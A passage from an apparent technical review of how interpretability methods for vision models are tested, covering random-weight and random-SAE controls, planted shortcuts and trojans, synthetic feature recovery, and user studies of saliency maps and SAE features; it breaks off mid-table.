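Even the low overlap doesn't show that the networks use different evidence, because a sufficiency mask shows only one of the regions that would be enough. Suppose a picture has eight equally large strawberries, and any one of them is enough for either network to classify the picture correctly. Each network gives one strawberry a slightly higher score, perhaps because of its angle, and the search finds that one on every run. If the two networks' highest-scoring strawberries are unrelated, they match one time in eight, so the average overlap between networks is 0.125. Repeated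 runs on the same network agree perfectly, even though the same eight regions are sufficient for both networks.

Testing each network's masks on the other avoids this problem. As described earlier, masks made for ConvNeXt-Tiny worked at least as well on ViT-S/16 as ViT-S/16's own masks. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, keeping the 10% of pixels ranked highest by its own masks gave a class probability of 67.7%, compared with 53.6% for masks made for ViT-S/16 and 43.9% for pixels scattered at random. So ConvNeXt-Tiny can use much of the evidence in ViT-S/16's masks, though some of the evidence in its own masks is specific to it.

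Attributing the difference to architecture would also require comparing two copies of ViT-S/16 trained from different random initialisations. If their masks also correlated at only 0.3, the cause would be training rather than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

With SAEs, the control can randomise the SAE instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with three baselines:

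- Frozen decoder: every feature has a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only when the feature is active and how strongly.
- Soft-frozen decoder: directions start random and may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they started.
- Frozen encoder: what each feature responds to is random and fixed, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.

All the scored comparisons used language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Interpretability measures how accurately a language model can predict, from a feature's description, which texts activate the feature. Probing picks the one feature that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it predicts that concept. Random guessing scores 0.5 on both. Causal editing swaps feature strengths between words to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing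 others, such as the language people speak there.

The baselines score close to trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline achieves all three scores. The table shows the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
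| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder. Only the frozen encoder tests whether random features look interpretable, because in the other two baselines training still determines what activates a feature. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, while trained features averaged 0.90.

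The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to some learned direction, which is high for a space of 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to a learned direction to about 0.3. Under this stricter limit, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

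In significance tests with three runs each, trained SAEs explained more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did better in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Their advantage was often small.

The editing score is a weak test in some of these comparisons. It averages success at changing one fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

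Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. That seems right. The results don't show that random features are as good as trained ones, but a probing score of 0.72 is much less impressive when fixed random directions can reach 0.69.

### Random features in vision models

There is less evidence for vision models. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with entirely random ones on four layers of CLIP, but they only looked at images that activated each feature and reported no scores. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had a clearer meaning than the random ones, while many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

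Olson and colleagues do give numbers for their comparison of DINOv2's SAE features with random directions, described earlier. The result changes little when the required coverage drops from 0.99 to 0.75 (593 features against 6). However, the random directions had no trained encoder, so they are an easier control to beat than the frozen decoder.

Li (2026) trained frozen-decoder SAEs on vision models as a control for a different question (*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*). The table compares them with ordinary SAEs.

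| Model and layer | Variance explained, trained | Variance explained, random directions | Active features, trained | Active features, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 89.5% | 81.5% | 552 | 1,177 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 90.4% | 86.0% | 223 | 929 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 (half as many features) | 95.5% | 89.3% | 76 | 389 |

An SAE with random directions can explain more than 80% of the variance in a vision model's activations, but it needs two to five times as many active features as a trained SAE. At DINOv2's layer 6, it uses more active features than the activation has dimensions. Reporting the variance explained without the number of active features would hide most of the benefit of training.

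These figures don't show how well the random directions would do at naming, probing or editing in a vision model. A fair comparison would also need more than one interpretability score, because Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual scores for vision SAEs don't correlate with one another.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

A trained SAE can also find sensible features in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. They then tested whether a language model could use each feature's description to pick out the words that activated that feature.

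In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between them was larger in the smallest models. In a control, a trained model received random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time a word appeared. The scores dropped almost to chance, which shows that the test can detect meaningless features.

This is probably because the text already has a structure that a random network preserves. If every occurrence of "strawberry" enters the network as the same vector, it comes out as a recognisable vector too, and an SAE can find it. Such a feature could be a faithful account of the random network, as Heap and colleagues point out, since the network does preserve its inputs, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

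One difference they found was that features in later layers of trained models were active on a wider range of words, as we would expect if those features represent more abstract things. In random models, features at every depth were active on only one or a few words.

Photographs also have structure of this kind. Patches of green grass give a vision transformer similar input values wherever they appear, so an SAE trained on a transformer with random weights might well find a "green" feature. The green features at the start of the Granny Smith circuit described earlier could therefore arise without training the vision model, whereas a feature that responds to Granny Smith apples from many angles would be harder to explain without that training. Training an SAE in the same way on a copy of the vision model with random weights would show which features depend on the model's training.

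### Features that change between runs

A second SAE trained on the same activations often doesn't find the same features as the first, though it should if those features are units of the model. Fel and colleagues found that small changes to the data could change a vision SAE's dictionary considerably, and that older dictionary methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. Their archetypal SAEs, which build every direction from real activations, were meant to combine stability with accurate reconstruction.

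Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this stability is an artefact. Researchers usually measure it by pairing the features of two trained dictionaries and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. But archetypal SAEs start with each direction set to one of the stored cluster centres, so if two runs share the same centres, their dictionaries are identical before training begins. They may end up similar because neither has moved far. Korznikov and colleagues saw similarly slow movement in an SAE trained on a language model. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, close to its final 86%, while most of its directions were still near their random starting points. A fairer test would give each archetypal run its own starting point, or give ordinary SAEs a shared one.

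Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects either, because two features can point the same way but be active on different patches. Li therefore compared what the features do. For each model and layer, Li trained five SAEs from different random starts, sampled 128 features from each, and paired every feature with its closest match in each of the other four. Li then ablated the feature and its match separately and compared the changes in the model's output:

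output error = (squared difference between the two changes) ÷ (squared size of the first change)

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. If both changes are equally large, the angle between them can then be at most about 29 degrees.

The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with 3,072 features. With 6,144 features, the DINOv2 layer 11 rate fell to 41%, so a larger dictionary seems to make individual features less reproducible. Requiring a feature to pass in all four other runs reduced the first three rates to 8%, 33% and 58%.

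The same comparison at the SAE's own layer shows why direction isn't enough:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two directions, ρ is the similarity of the features' strengths across patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two identical features have an error of 0. If they share a direction and overall strength but ρ is 0.5, the error is 1, as large as if the second SAE had no such feature. An error of 0.25 or less requires c × ρ to be at least 0.87. This calculation takes little compute, and it predicted the result of the output test for all but about 1% of pairs.

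Li reports that no feature passed when its match came from an SAE with random directions. This was almost certain in advance, because the closest of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with a given feature, which puts the layer error above 0.98. A stricter control used SAEs trained on artificial activations with the same average correlations as the real ones. Only 1 of 5,120 pairs passed, so the features that recur depend on more than those correlations.

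One run might also split a feature that another run keeps whole. Li tested this by replacing each feature with the best weighted combination of features from the other SAE, but at layer 6 of DINOv2 the number that passed rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. These SAEs were trained on only 4,000 photographs, and many had hundreds of features active at once, so larger and sparser SAEs might do better or worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues that SAEs can behave well without learning reproducible features.

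An ablation result can be true even if the feature is unstable. If removing a "blue feathers" feature changes the model's prediction from blue jay to nutcracker, the model does respond to that edit, whether or not another SAE has the same feature. But the instability casts doubt on the claim that "blue feathers" is one of the model's own units. Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which groups of features spanned the same part of activation space in different runs, although the individual features differed. In such a case, the group may describe something in the model even though its division into individual features does not.

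## Tests on models and data with a known answer

An explanation that depends on the model's weights and reappears on every run can still be wrong about the model. To check for this, researchers build cases where they know the answer. They might add a watermark to most of the dog pictures in a training set, train a classifier to tell dogs from cats, and see whether an explanation of its predictions points to the watermark.

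### Planted shortcuts and labelled objects

A careful test with a planted shortcut has four steps:

1. Add a mark to the training pictures so that it helps to predict the class, and train a model on them.
2. Test the model on pictures in which the mark no longer predicts the class. If accuracy falls, the model relies on the mark.
3. Train another model on pictures in which the mark is equally common in every class.
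4. Explain both models' answers on the same pictures. A method that detects reliance on the mark should give different results for the two models.

Step 2 matters because a model may ignore an available shortcut. Without the comparison in steps 3 and 4, a method that highlights anything eye-catching would pass the test.

Many benchmarks instead compare explanations with human-made outlines or labels. This mostly measures plausibility, since the outline of a dog is the same whatever the classifier relies on. Even when a watermark has been planted as a shortcut, a sufficiency mask can correctly leave it out if the dog alone is also enough for the answer "dog", as with the two strawberries.

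### Planted bugs, trojans and artificial birds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested saliency methods on four kinds of bug: a misleading cue in the training pictures, wrong training labels, randomised weights, and test pictures unlike the training data. They questioned whether one explanation should work equally well for all four. A map can highlight a misleading cue, but a wrong training label leaves nothing in the test picture to highlight. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) covers a harder case, where the user doesn't know which cue to look for. A test usually counts as a success if the map covers the planted mark, but a real auditor would also have to realise that the highlighted area is a problem.

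Casper and colleagues (2023) tested 16 saliency methods on networks with trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a small trigger appears in the picture. They ran each method on pictures with triggers and measured the average difference per pixel between its map and a perfect map, which is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map.

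Scoring worse than a blank map is less serious than it sounds, because a map can do so and still show the trigger clearly. If the trigger covers 4% of the picture, a blank map has an error of 0.04, while a map with a value of 0.8 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has an error of 0.056. But a blank map is also easy to beat, since a map that marked only one pixel of the trigger would have a lower error.

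Hesse and colleagues introduced FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, in 2023. Its 50 classes combine 26 different parts, according to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), and researchers can change a whole beak or tail instead of blanking out pixels. *ConEx* (2026) reports that a part counts as important if it receives at least a set share of the map's total, and that the overall score is the average of the completeness, correctness and contrastivity scores. This average can hide a low score on one measure, because scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give the same result as 0.7 on all three.

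Knowing how the birds were put together also doesn't tell us what a classifier relies on, because it might recognise a species by its beak alone. To find out what a particular model relies on, we have to change the parts and run the model again.

Saliency maps can't show some shortcuts, because they can't highlight something missing from a picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a mark to a growing share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10. As the share grew, the network made more mistakes on ships with the mark and on dogs without it. The missing mark may have caused the mistakes on unmarked dogs.

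### A watermark that maps highlight either way

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) carried out all four steps with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, on half of the dogs and half of the cats in another, and on none in a third. They trained 25 networks on each set. The table shows how well the networks separated dogs from cats, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

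| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| On half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row clearly relied on the watermark. Clark and colleagues applied five saliency methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. When the watermark was visible, its area received about twice the average importance per pixel, regardless of the network's training data. Depending on the method, the watermark's visibility explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training or equally common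 across classes.

These maps are therefore almost useless for telling whether a network has learned the watermark as a shortcut. Some may still be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks did worse on pictures that had them, so the watermark affected their output and a faithful map might highlight it. Clark and colleagues point out that networks that saw it equally often on cats and dogs may also need to detect it in order to ignore it. Comparing each network's output on a picture with and without the watermark would show how much importance a map should give it.

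A further experiment is harder to explain in this way. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that larger numbers meant darker pixels, and trained new networks. The new networks were about as accurate as the originals, but two of the five methods now gave the bright watermark less importance than its surroundings instead of more. Those two methods seem to depend heavily on the raw pixel values, the same weakness that makes input × gradient maps resemble the picture.

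None of the five methods searches for a mask, so the result may not apply to SEAMS. Clark and colleagues also ignored plus and minus signs, and doing so had hidden differences between maps in the earlier tests with random weights.

Other recent tests are more favourable to explanations. *Hide and Seek* (2026) raised the rate of a planted shortcut from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and measured how much importance its method gave to real concepts. This importance fell as the classifier relied more on the shortcut. The correlation between this importance and the resulting gap in accuracy was 0.85 on pictures of celebrities and 0.82 on everyday scenes. Varying the strength of a shortcut is a better test than only comparing models with and without it. But with only 11 rates, any quantity that falls fairly steadily as the shortcut spreads will have a high correlation.

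*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) sums saliency within named regions across many images. In its tests, this method detected shortcuts even when they appeared in only a small share of the images, where someone checking a few maps by eye could easily miss them.

### Training a model to have sensible explanations

One form of explanation-guided learning trains a model so that its saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that people know it should use. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tests whether this training also changes what the model relies on.

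The researchers pasted clothing items from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a particular background type, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. In one test set, it matched the class as often as in training, and in another it was assigned at random. They trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer with four kinds of guidance.

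| Guidance | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Pictures that show only the item, on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | A penalty for confident answers when the item is hidden |
| Invariance | A penalty for saliency outside the item |
| Alignment | A reward for saliency maps that match the item's outline |

The guidance that most improved the saliency maps had little effect on the models' behaviour. Invariance and alignment guidance made the maps more plausible, raising the share of saliency on the item by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Sufficiency guidance raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller improvements in the maps.

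Dembinsky and colleagues measured reliance more directly by subtracting accuracy on pictures showing only the shortcut from accuracy on pictures showing only the item. Sufficiency gave the most reliable improvement, mainly for coloured squares and strongly linked backgrounds. It worked less well for tints, because cutting out the item doesn't remove the tint from it. This measure favours sufficiency, since the item-only test pictures have the same plain background as its extra training pictures. The accuracy gains on ordinary test pictures don't have this bias.

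They also tested the faithfulness of six explanation methods by removing pixels in both orders, with more weight on the early steps. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, sufficiency made the ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the item, but the faithfulness score fell for all six methods. This could be partly because sufficiency makes a network less sensitive to the plain fill that the test uses, so its prediction might take longer to change no matter which pixels the test removes. But replacing the fill with added noise led to similar conclusions, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

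With the coloured square at 95%, combining all four kinds of guidance improved accuracy, reliance on the item and the plausibility of the maps, but made the maps less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that guidance had shifted the maps towards the item more than it had increased the network's reliance on it. The unguided network's maps could score well on faithfulness because they highlighted the square it was using.

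Ordinary classifiers aren't trained to have sensible maps, so the gap between maps and behaviour may be smaller for them. But people often infer that a model has switched from relying on the shortcut to relying on the object because its map has moved that way, and the experiment shows that the map alone is not enough evidence for this.

### Recovering known features from simulated activations

Nobody can list all the features of a real vision model, so the most direct test of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones, and looked for the SAE direction closest to each true direction.

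When all the true features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more but recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any SAE direction. TopK, the fourth type, recovered 99.9%. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, and the other SAEs failed because of their design or training. The difference in design can be small, since BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch, while TopK limits it for each input.

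In a more realistic version, the most common features could be active in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types of SAE now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common.

Those low percentages are less surprising given that some features are much more common than others. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the rare features. But frequency can't explain why SAEs also missed features when all the features were equally common, or why TopK found about five times as many features as the others for the same variance explained.

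Rare features that an SAE misses could matter a lot in an audit. If a ruler appears in one skin photograph in 10,000, failing to reconstruct it adds almost nothing to the total error, so the SAE may have no feature for it even if the classifier relies on the ruler whenever it appears.

The simulation has no vision model, and its features occur independently, unlike leaves and strawberries, which often appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made larger artificial data sets for *SynthSAEBench*, with features that are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. They also found that good reconstruction didn't guarantee good features. The Matching Pursuit SAE, for example, improved its reconstruction by using the noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features.

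### Annotated concepts and edited pictures

For real vision models, the closest substitute for a list of true features is a list of concepts that people have labelled. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used labelled bird parts and colours from CUB, which contains bird photographs, and labelled objects from COCO, which contains everyday scenes. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 that each represent a whole image.

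Each concept was first matched to up to three features. A match scores well if at least one of the features is active on most pictures with the concept and all of them are inactive on most pictures without it. Using several features consistently scored better than using one. Several features help when an SAE has one feature for spotted sparrows and another for spotted thrushes, since either can indicate spots. But if the SAE represents "striped belly" with one feature for stripes and another for bellies, this rule counts every striped wing and every plain belly as a striped belly.

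Like top pictures, these matches can't separate properties that usually appear together, such as long beaks and reeds. Klotz and colleagues therefore had an image generator change one labelled property of a bird, or remove one type of object from a scene, and keep the rest the same. They checked the results automatically and by hand. Their score is

score = change for the added concept − change for the removed concept

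where each change is the rise in the share of pictures that activate the matched features. Suppose an edit replaces solid bellies with spotted ones. If the "spotted" features go from active in 10% of pictures to 60%, and the "solid" features from 70% to 40%, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

An untrained SAE and random activations both scored close to zero, while trained SAEs scored clearly higher. Some older measures failed this check. One, which measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature most strongly are to each other, was nearly the same for trained and untrained SAEs. Another, which measures whether similar pictures stay close together, was higher for the untrained SAE.

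For TopK SAEs on birds, features matched the labels better as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the correlation between how well features matched the labels and how they responded to edits was about zero or negative. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend medium-sized dictionaries. That advice depends on the labels, however, because a feature for something nobody labelled does not improve the score, even if the model represents it.

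The score on edited pictures is better evidence that a feature is named correctly than a gallery of the pictures that activate it most. But it isn't evidence that a model uses the feature, because the score is calculated without any classifier's output.

### Looking for a shortcut with features

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built a shortcut into a set of real X-rays and looked for it with SAE features. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The researchers chose 1,152 training X-rays so that every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. They then trained a simple classifier on the outputs of an X-ray vision transformer, leaving the transformer's weights unchanged.

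The test set had four equal groups, with every combination of collapsed lung and drain. The classifier got only 33.3% right in its worst group, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. To find the cause, the researchers took these steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on the transformer's outputs.
2. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without a collapsed lung.
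3. They had a language model describe each feature and rate from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a misleading cue, without seeing any drain labels.

One feature, which the language model described as a chest drain crossing the chest, scored 9. Other high-scoring features responded to heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edge of the picture. The researchers estimated directions in activation space from the 38 features that scored at least 8, then trained a new classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions. With some forms of the penalty, worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded that of balanced training.

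This is encouraging, because nobody told the language model to look for drains. But the researchers did use drain labels to balance the X-rays from which they estimated the directions, and to choose settings on a validation set. Each test group also had only 25 patients, so one patient changes the group's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

The evidence that the classifier relied on drains is that its accuracy was poor in the worst group and recovered under the penalty. Finding a drain feature doesn't by itself show that the classifier used it. Nobody tested the features for heart-monitor leads or printed text separately, so some of them may be false alarms.

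Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed known cues from CLIP. On Waterbirds, a data set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, they selected SAE features that were more active on one type of background and set them to zero. CLIP's accuracy in the worst group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best layer. On celebrity portraits, removing hair-colour features raised the worst-group accuracy for gender from 77.8% to 81.1%. Doing the same with the model's own neurons had little or no effect. When they accepted some loss of accuracy in other groups, worst-group accuracy rose to as much as 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on the portraits.

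The small gain on Waterbirds could mean that the features captured only part of the background, or that CLIP's mistakes had other causes, since this copy of CLIP was never trained on the data set. A network trained to use the shortcut makes a cleaner test. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) used such networks, but replaced the SAE with non-negative matrix factorisation, an older dictionary method that builds activations by adding directions and never subtracting them.

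The search for suspicious concepts starts from the network's mistakes and moves the activations slightly towards the right answer. A concept is suspicious if this step tends to switch it on when the network has missed a class, and off when the network has wrongly chosen that class. On Waterbirds, the suspicious concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. Suppressing the suspicious concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points.

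On celebrity portraits, where gender was a misleading cue for hair colour, the suspicious concepts had a correlation of only 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for the others. Suppressing them still improved performance by up to 10.4 points. An improvement after suppression is evidence that the network relied on something in those directions, but not that the directions correspond to the planted cue. The same caution applies to the graffiti features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, although its tests used pictures that contained only the suspected cue.

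None of these studies compares SAE features with sufficiency masks on the same network. Clark and colleagues' watermark networks would suit this comparison. SEAMS masks would succeed where the five saliency methods largely failed if they covered the watermark more often for networks that had learned it as a shortcut than for networks trained with it equally often on cats and dogs. For SAEs, the test would be to set a watermark feature to zero, which should change the answer much more in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

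## Studies with human and automated judges

For most models, researchers have no planted watermark or labelled bird part to check an explanation against, so they often ask people to judge it. People can rate whether the explanation makes sense, which measures plausibility, or use it to predict what the model will do. Researchers can check these predictions against the model's actual output, so they can provide some evidence about faithfulness.

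### Finding an explanation helpful

Asking whether an explanation makes sense invites confirmation bias. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that someone who sees a saliency map highlight an object tends to conclude that the network uses that object. They will therefore accept a wrong map if the network uses something else. When the map highlights something unexpected, they can't tell whether the map or the network is at fault.

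People can also think saliency maps help them when the maps make them less accurate. *Why do These Match?* (2019) tested saliency maps for a model that judges how similar two pictures are. On pictures of outfits, people who saw the maps answered questions about the model less accurately than people who saw only the pictures, yet everyone in the first group said the maps had helped. On pictures of animals, the maps improved accuracy.

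*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found a similar gap for text and tabular data: users' ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them. The paper describes two prediction tests. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output after a change to the input. The second test suits sufficiency masks, because someone who understands a mask on the left strawberry should expect the model's answer to stay the same when the right one is removed.

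### Predicting a model from its saliency maps

The main studies of saliency maps date from 2020 and 2021. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice some image features that a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output on new images.

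Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users whether a network's label for a picture was correct. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. These kinds included extremal perturbation, which is a sufficiency mask, and a control map from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The table shows the average percentage of correct judgements.

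| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation mask | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of map didn't differ significantly. On dog breeds, people scored significantly lower with the sufficiency masks than with no explanation. The network was wrong on two thirds of these pictures, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

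Nguyen and colleagues then reweighted the results to match the usual mix of ImageNet pictures. Automatically accepting labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time. People who saw any of the three kinds of map, including the one that ignores the classifier, scored roughly 6 to 8 points above the automatic rule. A map can therefore help with this task without containing any information about the model, perhaps by drawing attention to the object. Participants also judged whether the label was true, rather than predicting what the network would output.

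Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested the second question directly with 1,150 participants. Each person studied five pictures with the model's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map, then predicted the model's answers on seven new pictures. Participants completed three such rounds, each with different pictures. The researchers hid the maps during the tests, so a map couldn't help just by revealing the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

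| Task | No map | Map that ignores the model | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a model that uses the background | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Two species of fox that the model often confuses | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

Over all three rounds, some methods helped significantly with the huskies and the leaves, but none of the six helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the model responds to pointed ears or wide ones. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

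The deletion score didn't predict which methods would help, and some of the methods that scored best on it were among the least useful. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the deletion score depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels, and six methods is a small sample for a correlation.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 participants in total. When people saw a single prediction with its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct bird identifications and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In a harder task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and had to pick the one the model had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants picked the model's class 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong.

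The same task included BagNet, a model that builds a heatmap of evidence for each class, sums each heatmap and picks the class with the highest total. These heatmaps are faithful by construction, and people only had to find the strongest of four. On birds, they succeeded 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. So people can predict poorly even from a faithful explanation, because they may be unable to read it. Good predictions are stronger evidence about faithfulness, unless a map made for a different model helps just as much.

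### Judging one feature at a time

If saliency maps fail because they don't show what to look for, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features might do better, since they identify a property. But studies of individual features mostly ask people to predict what activates the feature, not what the model does. In the task described in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), participants choose which of two pictures strongly activates a given unit, and the unit's score is the percentage who choose correctly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found no strong relationship between how interpretable people found a network's own units and how rarely those units were active. This is a reason not to assume that an SAE's sparsity makes its features understandable.

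*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) automates part of the judgement. Its monosemanticity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another:

score = sum over pairs of (aₙ × aₘ × similarity) ÷ sum over pairs of (aₙ × aₘ)

Here aₙ and aₘ are the feature's strengths on two different pictures, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a separate vision model measures the similarity. To check the score, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of pictures was more focused on one thing. They agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two sets' scores were less than 0.1 apart to 93.5% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart.

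The highest score among CLIP's own units was 0.01 at every layer tested, while the best SAE features reached 1.00. But comparing only the best features favours large dictionaries, and a feature active on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

### A language model names a feature and predicts it

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language models, the autointerpretability score, to vision SAEs. A language model has to name a feature and then use the name to predict the feature's strength:

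1. Train an SAE on a vision model's patch activations.
2. Cut each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and have a captioning model describe each of the 16 tiles.
3. Find the ten pictures that activate the feature most. Give the language model the captions and feature strengths for five of them, and ask what they have in common.
4. Give it that answer and the captions for the other five pictures and five random ones. Ask it to predict the strength for each of the 160 tiles, from 0 to 10.
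5. Correlate the predictions with the real strengths.

A score of 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no relationship. Chiaburu and colleagues averaged the score over 200 features for each of 27 combinations of data set, vision model and SAE type. The three data sets were a set of bird images, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech 101, a collection of everyday objects and animals. The three models were DINOv2, a supervised vision transformer and SigLIP. The three types of SAE had 12,288 features each.

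| SAE type | Features active per patch | Variance explained | Mean score, lowest to highest | Average of the nine means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | about 6,100 | 93% to 99% | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.26 |
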